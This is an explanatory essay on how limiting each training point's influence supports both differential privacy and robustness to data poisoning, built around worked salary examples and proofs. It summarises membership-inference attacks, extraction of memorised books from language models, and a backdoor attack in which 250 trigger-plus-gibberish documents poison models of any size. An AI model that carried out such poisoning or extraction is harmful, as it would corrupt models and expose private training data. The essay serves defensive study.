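# Why privacy and robustness to data poisoning both rely on limiting the influence of any single training point

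## What does it mean for one training point to have influence?

Machine learning fits a model, a program with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), to a collection of examples called the training data. Each example is a training point, or record, such as a labelled photograph, a patient's file or a web page. A training method is private if the model it produces reveals little about any one record, and robust to data poisoning if the model is usable even when someone has tampered with some of the records. Privacy theory developed mostly in computer science, around databases of personal information. Robustness theory is older and comes from statisticians who worried about outliers and wrong assumptions. The two theories overlap a lot. Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-preserving parametric inference*, calls the standard definition of privacy very similar to the intuitive idea of robustness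 in statistics, which is that no small portion of the data should influence an analysis too much.

The influence of a training point is how much the trained model, or its output, changes when someone adds, removes or replaces that point. A learning method is stable if its result changes little when one training point changes.

### How models leak their data

Any useful model contains some information about its training data. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguish patterns in a whole population, which a model should reveal, from information specific to one person's record, which it should not. They measure leakage of that specific information with a game between a trainer and an attacker. The trainer fits a model to a dataset either with or without that person's record. The attacker inspects the model and guesses whether the record was included.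 The more often the attacker guesses right, the more the model leaks about that person.

Membership inference, the practical version of this game, is an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. If the dataset consists of one clinic's patients, a correct guess reveals medical information about a person. Most attacks use the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example, because the loss tends to be lower on training examples.

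Attacks of this kind work on language models, but only modestly. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text. This let them compare a target model's loss on any document with the losses of many models that had trained on it and many that had not. They measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When models made one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, as is usual, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699 and did not steadily rise or fall with model size. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC to 0.797 for a model of 140 million parameters.

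Extraction is a cruder leak, in which the attacker gets the model to output stretches of its training text. In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues used models of the Llama 3 70B family to rebuild almost all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which covers 200 books and 14 models, reports that most models hardly retain some of the books, while the largest Llama models appear to have memorised a few in full. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, output two complete novels still under copyright, *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word, in tests that covered only fourteen books.

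These results probably don't prove that single training points can have huge influence. Ma, Domingo and colleagues found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, which they take as a sign of duplication in the training data. If the data contains many copies of a famous book and quotations from it, deleting one copy may change almost nothing. Membership inference and extraction also pick out different documents. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 1,000 documents that their attack marked most confidently as members, 713 of which really were. The easiest would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

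### What a poisoner can do

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the trained model does. Attackers can do this because developers gather much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) surveys these attacks, which work even on simple models. One attack targets SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages marked as spam. Attackers can fill spam with words from ordinary correspondence, so that a filter trained on it gives legitimate mail a high spam score.

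Goldblum and colleagues distinguish attacks that tamper only with the training data from backdoor attacks, which also need a change to the model's input once it is in use. Attacks on the training data alone can be indiscriminate or targeted. An indiscriminate attack (they call it "untargeted") damages the model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Their example reduces a model's fairness across a whole population. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on particular inputs or for particular people. Venomave, for example, makes a speech recogniser misclassify one person's utterance of one digit. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Backdoors are hard to find because the model seems normal to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

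Proofs require a precisely defined attacker. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) considers an attacker who knows the entire training set and the learning method, and can change, add or delete up to k items. The only thing this attacker does not know is the outcome of the random draws inside the training method. The number k is the attacker's budget, and a defence is better if it withstands a larger k.

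A poisoning attack can succeed with a tiny share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but 100 documents were too few. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack didn't require more documents, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of that model's training tokens.

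In this attack too, the influence comes from a group of documents. Souly and colleagues did not measure the effect of a single poisoned document, but the attack failed with 100, which suggests that one alone does very little. Limiting the influence of single points helps against such an attack only if the limit is tight enough to remain useful when 250 of them shift the model in the same direction. The privacy guarantee for several records at once, called group privacy, is also weaker than the guarantee for one.

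### Three ways to measure influence

How much a single point changes the result depends on which dataset the point is in. Suppose a firm has five employees with salaries of 30, 32, 35, 38 and 40 thousand, and publishes a typical salary. The mean is 35. If somebody replaces the 40 with 1,000, maliciously or by mistake, the mean rises to 227. The firm could instead clip each salary to the range from 0 to 100 before averaging, so that anything above 100 counts as 100 and anything below 0 counts as 0. The same replacement would then move the mean from 35 to 47. The median, or middle value, stays at 35 even without clipping.

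The most direct way to measure a point's influence is to remove it from the actual dataset and compute again. Removing the 40 lowers the mean to 33.75, so that salary had an influence of 1.25 on the mean, and it had an influence of 1.5 on the median. This is called the leave-one-out change. To measure it for a neural network, one trains a model with the point and another without it, then compares their losses on a test example. If the test example is the removed point itself, the comparison measures memorisation, which is how much more likely the model is to get an example right because it trained on that example.

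*Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) turns such comparisons into a single quantity. Training involves chance, so each dataset gives a distribution of possible predictions, and the quantity is the statistical distance between the distribution with the point and the one without it. It measures influence, memorisation or information leakage, depending on which distance is chosen and what is observed. In the paper's experiments it correlated strongly with the success of membership inference, as one would expect, because the strongest conceivable version of that attack is itself a leave-one-out experiment. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes this version, in which the attacker knows every record except the one in question and trains reference models on the rest. That assumption suits an auditor,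 though hardly a real intruder. *Why Train More?* (2023) uses one leave-one-out routine to estimate both the success of membership inference and the degree of memorisation. *SoK* (2023), a review of work on memorisation, concludes that points with more influence on the model are typically more open to privacy attacks. Retraining takes so much computation (100 hours of processor time for one experiment with small networks) that Ye and colleagues developed a formula to replace it.

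Statisticians had a formula of another kind decades earlier. Frank Hampel's influence function, from 1974, treats the data as a distribution F and asks what happens when a tiny share t of it moves to a single value z:

IF(z) = limit, as t goes to 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔ_z) − T(F)] / t

Here T is the statistic, such as the mean, and Δ_z puts all its weight on z. For the mean, the influence function is z minus the current mean, so a salary of 1,000 has an influence of 965. A sixth salary would carry one sixth of the weight, so adding this one to the five would move their mean by 965/6, or about 161. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest influence, in absolute value, that any z can have. It is infinite for the mean, because z can be arbitrarily large, and 65 for the clipped mean of these salaries.

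Hampel's function takes any distribution for F. With the observed salaries as F, it describes the dataset at hand. With an idealised model of how salaries arise, it describes influence on typical data, which is the main business of robust statistics. The field's basic picture is the contamination model, which *Perturbed M-Estimation* (2021) sets beside the definitions used in privacy. A statistician assumes that the data follow some well-behaved distribution F, but what actually arrives follows

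(1 − η)F + ηG

where η is the contaminated fraction and G can be anything at all. A robust estimator is a method whose answer stays accurate when a fraction η of well-behaved data gives way to arbitrary values. A poisoner is somewhat worse than the formula, since a poisoner can look at the good data first and choose which points to replace.

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one of the five salaries is enough to do this to the mean. The median stays between 30 and 40 when two are replaced, but replacing three can move it anywhere. As the sample grows, the mean's breakdown point tends to zero and the median's to one half. The median is steady here because the middle salaries in the good data lie close together.

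Learning theory has its own measures for typical data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define several, because they wanted to prove that a stable method performs about as well on new examples as on its training data. Under hypothesis stability, the change in loss after the removal of one point must be small on average over random draws of the training set and the test example. Their strongest notion, uniform stability, drops the averaging. A learning algorithm A has uniform stability β if, for every training set S, every point i in it and every example z,

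|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_{S∖i}, z)| ≤ β

where ℓ is the loss and S∖i is the training set without point i. Replacing a point amounts to one removal and one addition, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. Bousquet and Elisseeff reserve the word "stable" for algorithms whose β shrinks in proportion to 1/m, with m the number of training points.

Uniform stability considers all possible datasets, however strange, and so does privacy research. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record, and the sensitivity of a computation is the largest change in its output that replacing one record can cause in any dataset. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) points out that worst-case stability, when statisticians apply it to an estimate, is the same as global sensitivity in the privacy literature. This standard is so strict that, according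 to a result the paper cites, no algorithm that must produce sparse models, those with most parameters at zero, can meet it. A milder notion, average-case stability, also considers every possible dataset but averages over which of its points changes.

The salaries show how far the measures can disagree:

| | Mean | Mean clipped to 0–100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five salaries | 35 | 35 | 35 |
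| After 1,000 replaces 40 | 227 | 47 | 35 |
| Largest change from replacing any one of these five | unlimited | 14 | 3 |
| Largest change from one replacement in any dataset of five | unlimited | 20 | unlimited (100 with the same clipping) |

On this dataset, the median is by far the steadiest of the three, but in the worst case over all datasets it is less steady than the clipped mean. The values 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 have a median of 0, and changing one of the zeros to 100 moves the median to 100, the full width of the range. The clipped mean never moves by more than 100/n for n people, because each person contributes at most 100 to a sum that the firm then divides by n. A robust statistician can ignore the bad example because real salaries don't look like that, but a privacy guarantee that has to hold for every dataset must cover it.

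### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the two-world game into a requirement on the method. Let M be a randomised method, one that may give different outputs on the same data. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set O of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O)

The inequality means that swapping one person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. It holds in both directions, since either dataset can be D. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an outcome with a probability of 10 per cent can rise to at most about 11 per cent. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so the inequality barely limits how much the probability can change.

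The relaxed version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance:

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

The allowance δ has to be tiny. A method that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because changing one record alters the output only with probability 1/n. Yet the method completely exposes someone every time it runs. Avella-Medina therefore wants δ to be smaller than the inverse of any polynomial in n. He also notes that any further computation on a private output is just as private, provided it does not go back to the data. Predictions from a privately trained model therefore have the same privacy guarantee as the model.

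To satisfy this, a method needs enough randomness in its output to hide the largest change that one person could cause. Low sensitivity is not enough on its own. If the firm publishes its clipped mean of 35 exactly, anyone who knows four of the salaries can multiply by five, subtract 135, and get the fifth, 40. The same calculation works with 5,000 employees, even though each person has very little influence on the mean.

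The Laplace mechanism, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does this in the simplest way. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is exp(−|x|/b)/(2b). The scale b is the average size of the noise, and the mechanism sets it to the sensitivity divided by ε. For the clipped mean the sensitivity is 100/n, so

b = 100/(nε)

To prove this, let c and c′ be the clipped means of two neighbouring datasets. At any published value y, the two densities are proportional to exp(−|y − c|/b) and exp(−|y − c′|/b), so their ratio is at most exp(|c − c′|/b). The means differ by at most 100/n, so the exponent is at most (100/n) · (nε/100) = ε.

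With five employees and ε = 1, the noise scale is 20. With the honest salaries, the published figure is centred on 35 and has about a 14 per cent chance of exceeding 60. Replacing the 40 with the 1,000 moves the centre to 47 and raises that chance to about 26 per cent. The ratio is 1.8, within the permitted 2.7. Noise with a scale of 20 makes the average of five salaries useless. But for 5,000 employees the scale falls to 0.02 thousand, an error of about 20 in a figure of 35,000, and the published average is usable. DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy, likewise caps each example's contribution and adds noise.

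The person who swapped in the false salary was poisoning the data, and a privacy guarantee limited how far the swap could shift the odds. Strobel and Shokri write that robustness against poisoning "aligns well with data privacy", although differential privacy deals with worst-case changes to single records and robustness with restricted changes to groups of them. A stronger claim, which needs testing, is that membership inference and poisoning both depend on training points whose influence is large relative to the randomness in the output. If it is true, a training method that limits the influence of every point should make both attacks less effective.

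## How does one bound on influence give both guarantees?

The sensitivity Δ of a computation limits the effect of a group of records as well as a single record. An attacker who replaces k records could do so one at a time, moving the output by at most Δ each time and so by at most kΔ in total. This guarantee against poisoning needs no randomness. For the mean of 10,000 salaries, each clipped to the range from 0 to 100,000, Δ is 10, so fifty false salaries shift the mean by at most 500, whatever their values.

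A privacy guarantee needs randomness. The Laplace mechanism hides any one record by adding noise of scale Δ/ε, so for a given ε, a larger Δ requires more noise. A firm that has worked out Δ can use it both to bound how much a poisoner can change the output and to choose the noise.

### The sensitivity of a trained model

For an average, Δ follows from the clipping range. It is harder to find for a trained model, whose parameters are the solution of an optimisation problem. Regularised regression is a case where the answer is simple. It chooses the vector of parameters θ that minimises

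R(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)] + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on record z, ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large parameters (regularisation). In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) proved a bound on how far one record can move the minimum if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and its slope is never more than 1. Their argument works for any limit L on the slope.

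Replacing one record changes R by (1/n) times the difference between two losses. The slope of that change is at most 2L/n. At the new minimum the new objective is flat, so the old objective has a slope of at most 2L/n there. But the penalty makes the old objective curve upwards in every direction, and its slope grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from its own minimum. The two minima are therefore at most

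Δ = 2L/(λn)

apart. With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, one record moves the parameters by at most 0.02 and fifty records by at most 1.0.

Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, has L = 1 when every input is a vector of length at most 1. It multiplies the input by the parameters to get a score, and the sign of the score determines the class. Replacing fifty records can change any input's score by at most 1.0, so it cannot flip a prediction whose score is more than 1.0 from zero, which corresponds to a confidence above 73 per cent.

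To make the model private, Chaudhuri and colleagues use output perturbation, which adds a random vector b to the trained parameters. They draw b with a density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/Δ), and the privacy proof is the same as for the Laplace mechanism, with lengths in place of absolute values. The average length of this noise is Δ/ε times the number of parameters. For a model with ten parameters and ε = 1, it is 0.2, which is ten times the largest shift one record can cause and a fifth of the largest shift fifty can cause. The noise can therefore hide one person's record and still leave a coordinated attack by fifty people clearly visible.

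The formula for Δ requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. A defender can instead start from the privacy guarantee, since any differentially private method resists some poisoning, however it achieves privacy.

### From privacy to poisoning

The idea is nearly as old as differential privacy. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar studied auctions and similar schemes, where participants may gain by lying. They pointed out that differential privacy limits each participant's effect on the outcome, which leaves them little reason to lie. In 2009, Dwork and Lei observed that private algorithms are also robust in the statistical sense.

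To extend the guarantee to k records, let D₀ be the clean dataset and Dₖ the poisoned one, with a chain of datasets between them that each differ from the last in one record. Differential privacy applies to every link in the chain:

P(M(Dₖ) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ O) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(D₀) ∈ O)

This is group privacy. The set O can contain whatever the attacker wants, such as all the models that would approve one fraudulent loan. If training on clean data produces such a model with a probability of 1 per cent, these are the limits after poisoning:

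| Records replaced | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | over 100% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% | over 100% |
| 10 | 2.7% | over 100% | over 100% |
| 40 | 55% | over 100% | over 100% |
| 50 | over 100% | over 100% | over 100% |

A bound on the attacker's chance of success is useless once it exceeds 100 per cent. At ε = 8, a single record could multiply that chance by up to 2,981. Applying the inequality to the attacker's chance of failure helps very little. With 50 records at ε = 0.1, it guarantees only that this chance is at least 0.7 per cent.

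The bound depends only on the product kε, not on the size of the dataset. In the attack by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. If each document counts as one record, limiting the factor to 2.7 for 250 documents requires ε = 0.004. A larger ε is enough if the attacker's goal almost never happens without poison. If a clean model had a one-in-a-billion chance of learning to write gibberish after the trigger, ε = 0.064 would keep the poisoned model's chance below 1 per cent.

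In a short note, *Differential privacy and data poisoning* (2017), Jeff Wu suggests that such a weak guarantee might be useful where each record is a user's whole account and new accounts are expensive to create. His example is Netflix's dataset of about 100 million ratings by 500,000 users of 20,000 films. The average film has only 5,000 ratings, so an attacker who controls 1 per cent of the users can submit as many ratings for a typical film as all its honest users combined. Differential privacy does not stop this, but it does limit a cheaper attack in which one user gives bad ratings to every film but one.

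For that, the guarantee has to cover users rather than ratings. The average user in this dataset has rated 200 films. If a system protects each rating separately, that user is a group of 200 records, and the factor e^ε for one rating becomes e^(200ε) for the user.

Wu himself raised the main objection, that the attacker chooses the size of the group, so nobody can assume that kε is small. He hoped a company could catch large groups by other means, such as checking patterns of account creation, and use differential privacy only against the small ones.

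### How much an attacker can gain

Attackers often care about more than the probability of one outcome. Ma and colleagues, in their study of poisoning against private learners, assign each possible model θ a cost C(θ), which is low when the model suits the attacker. An attacker who wants a particular model θ′ can use half the squared distance between θ and θ′. One who wants certain inputs to get false labels can use the model's loss on those inputs with the false labels attached. The attacker then looks for a poisoned dataset D̃ that minimises J(D̃), the average of C over the random draws in training. If C is never negative and the method is ε-differentially private, changing k records leaves the attacker with a cost of at least

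J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

where D is the clean dataset.

The proof extends group privacy from probabilities to averages. The average of a nonnegative quantity C is the area under the curve P(C > a) from a = 0 upwards. The height of the curve at each a is the probability of a set of models, so changing one record can shrink it by a factor of at most e^ε. The area therefore shrinks by at most the same factor. Repeating this for each of the k records gives the theorem.

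An attacker who wants to cut the cost by a factor τ must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 records, and reducing it to a tenth takes at least 24. If the attacker instead wants the model to be wrong, changing k records can multiply the model's average loss on the chosen inputs by at most e^(kε), even if the loss has no upper limit.

Many practical methods satisfy only (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and their protection is weaker. Ma and colleagues prove that in this case

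J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + s) − s, with s = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1)

where C̄ is the largest possible cost. The theorem needs such a maximum because models that appear with a probability of only δ could otherwise account for most of the clean cost, and poisoning might eliminate them entirely. With δ = 0 the cost can never reach zero. With δ above zero the bound does reach zero after finitely many changes. If the clean cost is half the maximum, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this happens at 86 records. The loss is small in this example, because at 86 records the theorem for δ = 0 guarantees only 0.02 per cent of the clean cost.

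The allowance δ does more damage when the attacker wants something very unlikely. Each link in the chain of datasets adds another δ, and every later link multiplies it by e^ε. An outcome with clean probability p can therefore reach

e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

For the one-in-a-billion backdoor, with 250 documents and ε = 0.064, the factor multiplying δ is about 130 million. To keep its contribution to the bound near 1 per cent, δ would have to be around 10⁻¹⁰. With the more ordinary value of 0.00001, the bound is useless. Wu noted that δ would be harmless on its own, since with ε = 0 a group of k people can change any probability by at most kδ. A defender would like this slow growth, but Wu doubted that useful algorithms with ε = 0 would be easy to find.

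### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also tested how much poisoned data private learners withstand in practice. They attacked output perturbation and objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the training objective before minimising it.

Their strongest attack first chooses which records to change by letting every record move, with a small penalty for each movement, and keeping the k that moved furthest. It then adjusts those k records by gradient descent, in small steps that each lower the attacker's objective, averaged over the noise. After every step, it brings the records back into the permitted range so that they aren't obviously false.

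One experiment used medical data on 310 orthopaedic patients and a private logistic regression with ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted ten similar patients with an abnormal spine to be classified as normal. The attack succeeded against both techniques in bringing the average loss on the false labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both classes equal probability. In another experiment, the model predicted the quality of 1,598 red wines with ε = 1, and the attacker wanted one of the worst to get a high rating. Changing 100 wines, or 6.3 per cent of the data, substantially reduced the loss that the attacker was trying to minimise. The theorem offers no protection against that many changes, since it allows this loss to fall by a factor of e^100.

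As predicted, attacks became more effective as the attacker changed more records and as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. But they did much less damage than the theorem permits. In a test with 317 artificial records and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to steer the model towards chosen parameters. The attacker's cost, which is lower when the attack is more successful, was 3.43 after 10 changes and 1.20 when the attacker could alter all 317 records, although the theorem would have allowed it to fall almost to zero. Ma and colleagues suggest that differential privacy may protect much better in practice than in theory.

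They offer two explanations for the gap, that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak. The bound is loose in some cases. Under output perturbation, the average squared distance between the model and the attacker's target includes the spread of the noise, which poisoning cannot remove. The theorem assumes only that the learner is private, so its bound falls towards zero anyway. But the failure of one attack is little evidence that others will fail, and a better attack might close some of the gap. The theorem also compares a private model only with the same model before poisoning, so a model that was already poor can satisfy it.

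### Robustness from a tiny failure probability

A statistician wants to know whether the answer is still accurate after an attack. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, showed that this depends on how rarely the private method fails on clean data. Suppose that it gives a good answer, by whatever standard the statistician chooses, except with probability β. The bad answers are a set of outcomes like any other, so group privacy applies to them. After k replacements the failure probability is at most e^(kε) · β, which is small as long as kε is well below log(1/β). For δ = 0, the method therefore withstands a corrupted fraction of about

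η ≈ log(1/β)/(εn)

up to a constant factor. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, call the connection folklore and state it with explicit constants. For any γ between 0 and 1, changing log(1/γ)/ε records raises the failure probability from β to at most β/γ.

Suppose n = 10,000 and ε = 1. If a method fails 1 per cent of the time, log(1/β) is 4.6, so the formula gives a fraction of 0.046 per cent, or between four and five records. Replacing just four records raises the bound on the failure probability to 55 per cent. If β is e^(−200), the fraction is 2 per cent, or 200 records. After 190 replacements, the failure probability is still at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

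The private mean of 10,000 clipped salaries has Laplace noise with a scale of 0.01 thousand, so the chance that the noise exceeds t thousand in either direction is e^(−100t). If a good answer must be within 2 thousand of the clean mean, the method fails with probability e^(−200), or roughly 1 in 10⁸⁷. If it must be within 0.046 thousand, the method fails with probability e^(−4.6), or about 1 per cent. The exponents match the limits on poisoning found by direct calculation, because 200 false salaries can shift the clipped mean by 2 thousand, and 4.6 would shift it by 0.046 thousand. So a method can tolerate more poisoned data if its user accepts a larger error.

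A probability as small as e^(−200) has to come from a proof, because nobody can run the method enough times to check it. Such a proof exists for the clipped mean because the distribution of the noise is known. Neural networks usually have no comparable proof of accuracy, so the theorem is mainly useful for statistical estimators.

A method can withstand a fixed share of bad data as the dataset grows only if its failure probability, β, shrinks exponentially with n. At ε = 1, tolerating 1 per cent requires a β of about e^(−100) for 10,000 records and e^(−10,000) for a million. Running a randomised algorithm several times and taking the median answer usually makes it more reliable, but Georgiev and Hopkins warn that here each run leaks more information. Ten runs multiply ε by ten, and log(1/β) also grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so the tolerated fraction hardly changes.

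The best private estimators often reach tiny failure probabilities by better means. Georgiev and Hopkins compare two algorithms for estimating a long list of averages of which only s are not zero. The slower algorithm needs a number of records proportional to s² + log(1/β), leaving aside smaller factors. Doubling the data that the s² term requires lets log(1/β) reach s², so the tolerated fraction of bad data doesn't shrink as s grows. The faster algorithm needs s² · log(1/β) records, so its tolerated fraction falls in proportion to 1/s². Both are private and accurate, but the theorem guarantees robustness to a sizeable share of bad data only for the slower one.

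When δ is above zero, Georgiev and Hopkins add a second limit on the fraction of poisoned records a method can tolerate, of about log(1/δ)/(εn + log n). At n = 10,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 0.14 per cent, or 14 records, even if the method never fails on clean data. Tolerating 200 poisoned records would require a δ of about e^(−200), far smaller than privacy researchers normally use.

The theorem also turns impossibility results for robustness into impossibility results for privacy. One example is testing whether d measurements are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 each, or clearly depart from that pattern. A number of samples proportional to d is enough without an adversary, but any test needs a number proportional to d² if an adversary can corrupt a constant share of the samples. A private test with a small enough failure probability is robust to such corruption, so Georgiev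 and Hopkins conclude that it also needs about d² samples. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem in the same way to study how accurately a private method can estimate an average when some prior knowledge about it is available. A fast private method that beat a certain error, with a failure probability exponentially small in the number of dimensions, would also solve a robust estimation problem. The paper gives strong evidence, but not proof, that this problem is too hard for any fast algorithm.

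## Can a robust method be turned into a private one?

Georgiev and Hopkins showed that a private method which almost never fails is also robust. Converting robust methods into private ones would be useful in practice, because statisticians have been designing robust estimators since the 1960s. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) argued from several examples that robust estimators are "an excellent starting point" for private ones.

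Robust methods are only a starting point because privacy also requires randomness. The Laplace mechanism can supply it, but it adds far too much noise to a median. If salaries range from 0 to 100,000, the median has a sensitivity of 100,000, so the noise has a scale of 100,000/ε however many people are in the data.

In most datasets, replacing one salary hardly moves the median. The largest change that one replacement can cause in the dataset at hand is called the local sensitivity. If the firm scales the noise to this smaller number, the amount of noise reveals information about the salaries. Suppose six of nine employees earn 30,000 and three earn 90,000. After any one replacement, at least five people still earn 30,000, so the local sensitivity is zero and the firm would add no noise and publish exactly 30,000. If one of the six earned 90,000 instead, the median would still be 30,000,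 but one more replacement could raise it to 90,000. The firm would then add noise with a scale of 60,000/ε. Anyone who sees exactly 30,000 published can therefore rule out the second dataset, even though it differs from the first in only one record.

### Propose-test-release

Dwork and Lei solved this problem with a procedure called propose-test-release. In a common version it works as follows:

1. The analyst proposes a bound B on the local sensitivity, without looking at the data.
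2. A program counts how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded B. Replacing one record changes this count by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 2/ε makes the count private at a cost of ε/2. If the noisy count is below 2·log(1/δ)/ε, the program stops and reports only that the test failed.
3. If the test succeeds, the program publishes the estimate with Laplace noise of scale 2B/ε, which costs the other ε/2.

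The guarantee is (ε, δ)-differential privacy, where δ covers the chance that a dataset that violates the bound passes the test because of the noise. Such a dataset has a count of zero, so it passes only if the noise alone exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability δ/2.

For example, suppose 1,001 salaries are spaced 50 apart from 10,000 to 60,000, so the median is 35,000. Let ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, and suppose the analyst proposes B = 2,000. Moving the 40 salaries just above the median to the top of the range would leave a gap of 2,050 above the median, and no smaller number of changes can push the local sensitivity above 2,000. The count is therefore 40, which is above the threshold of 27.6, so the test succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. The program then adds noise with a scale of 4,000 to the median, one twenty-fifth of what the Laplace mechanism would add. With nine salaries,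 the test would almost always fail, because changing five of them can move the median anywhere.

At ε = 0.1 the threshold rises to 276. To pass as reliably as before, the analyst needs a count of 400 and so has to propose B = 20,000. The noise then has a scale of 400,000, which makes the answer useless. Reducing ε by a factor of ten makes the noise a hundred times larger because B has to allow for about 1/ε changed records, and the last step divides B by ε again.

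Smooth sensitivity, an older technique that Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007, has the same weakness. It takes the local sensitivity of every possible dataset, multiplies each by a factor that falls exponentially with the dataset's distance from the actual data, and scales the noise to the largest result. This quantity changes only slightly when one record changes, so the amount of noise reveals little about any single record. But the reduction is mild for datasets within about 1/ε changes of the actual data, so high local sensitivity in any of them can also increase the noise. Asi and colleagues estimate that both techniques have about 1/ε times as much error as necessary.

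### The inverse-sensitivity mechanism

A better method doesn't add noise to the estimate at all. It considers every possible answer t and asks how many records would have to change before the robust estimator returned t. That number is the score of t. The method then publishes a random answer, with probabilities given by

P(t) ∝ exp(−ε · score(t)/2)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the inverse-sensitivity mechanism. It is a case of the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in their paper on auctions and which picks answers at random with a preference for good scores. Asi and colleagues trace this choice of score to work on genomic data from 2013.

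Suppose nine employees earn 26, 30, 32, 34, 35, 37, 38, 40 and 45 thousand, and the firm wants to publish the median as a whole number of thousands between 0 and 100. The true median, 35, has a score of 0. If somebody replaces the 26 with 36, the median becomes 36, so 36 has a score of 1. Moving the median up to 38 takes two replacements. Any answer at all is possible after five, because five equal salaries out of nine fix the median. At ε = 1, each further record multiplies an answer's weight by e^(−1/2), or 0.61:

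| Records that must change | Answers (thousands) | Weight of each | Chance of publishing one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 1 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 34, 36, 37 | 0.61 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 32, 33, 38 | 0.37 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 30, 31, 39, 40 | 0.22 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 26–29, 41–45 | 0.14 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 0–25, 46–100 | 0.08 | 52.4% |

The true median is the most likely single answer, but more than half the time the firm would publish a figure outside the range of its salaries, because there are 81 such figures, even though each is unlikely.

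More data solves this. If 101 people earn each of the nine salaries, the median is still 35, but moving it to 34, 36 or 37 now takes 51 changes. The chance of publishing anything other than 35 falls to about 1 in 40 billion. For the 1,001 evenly spaced salaries, the mechanism's typical error is 100 at ε = 1 and 1,000 at ε = 0.1. Propose-test-release added noise of 4,000 and 400,000 at those same values of ε.

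The mechanism is private because one record can change any score by at most 1. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, and suppose k changes to D are enough to make the estimator return t. Then k + 1 changes to D′ are enough, since the first can turn D′ into D. The same holds with D and D′ exchanged. So when one record changes, the weight of every answer changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights. A probability is a weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε. For example, if someone who earns 100 thousand replaces the person who earns 35 thousand, the chance of publishing 35 thousand falls from 7.9 to 3.7 per cent, a factor of 2.2, which is within the limit of 2.7.

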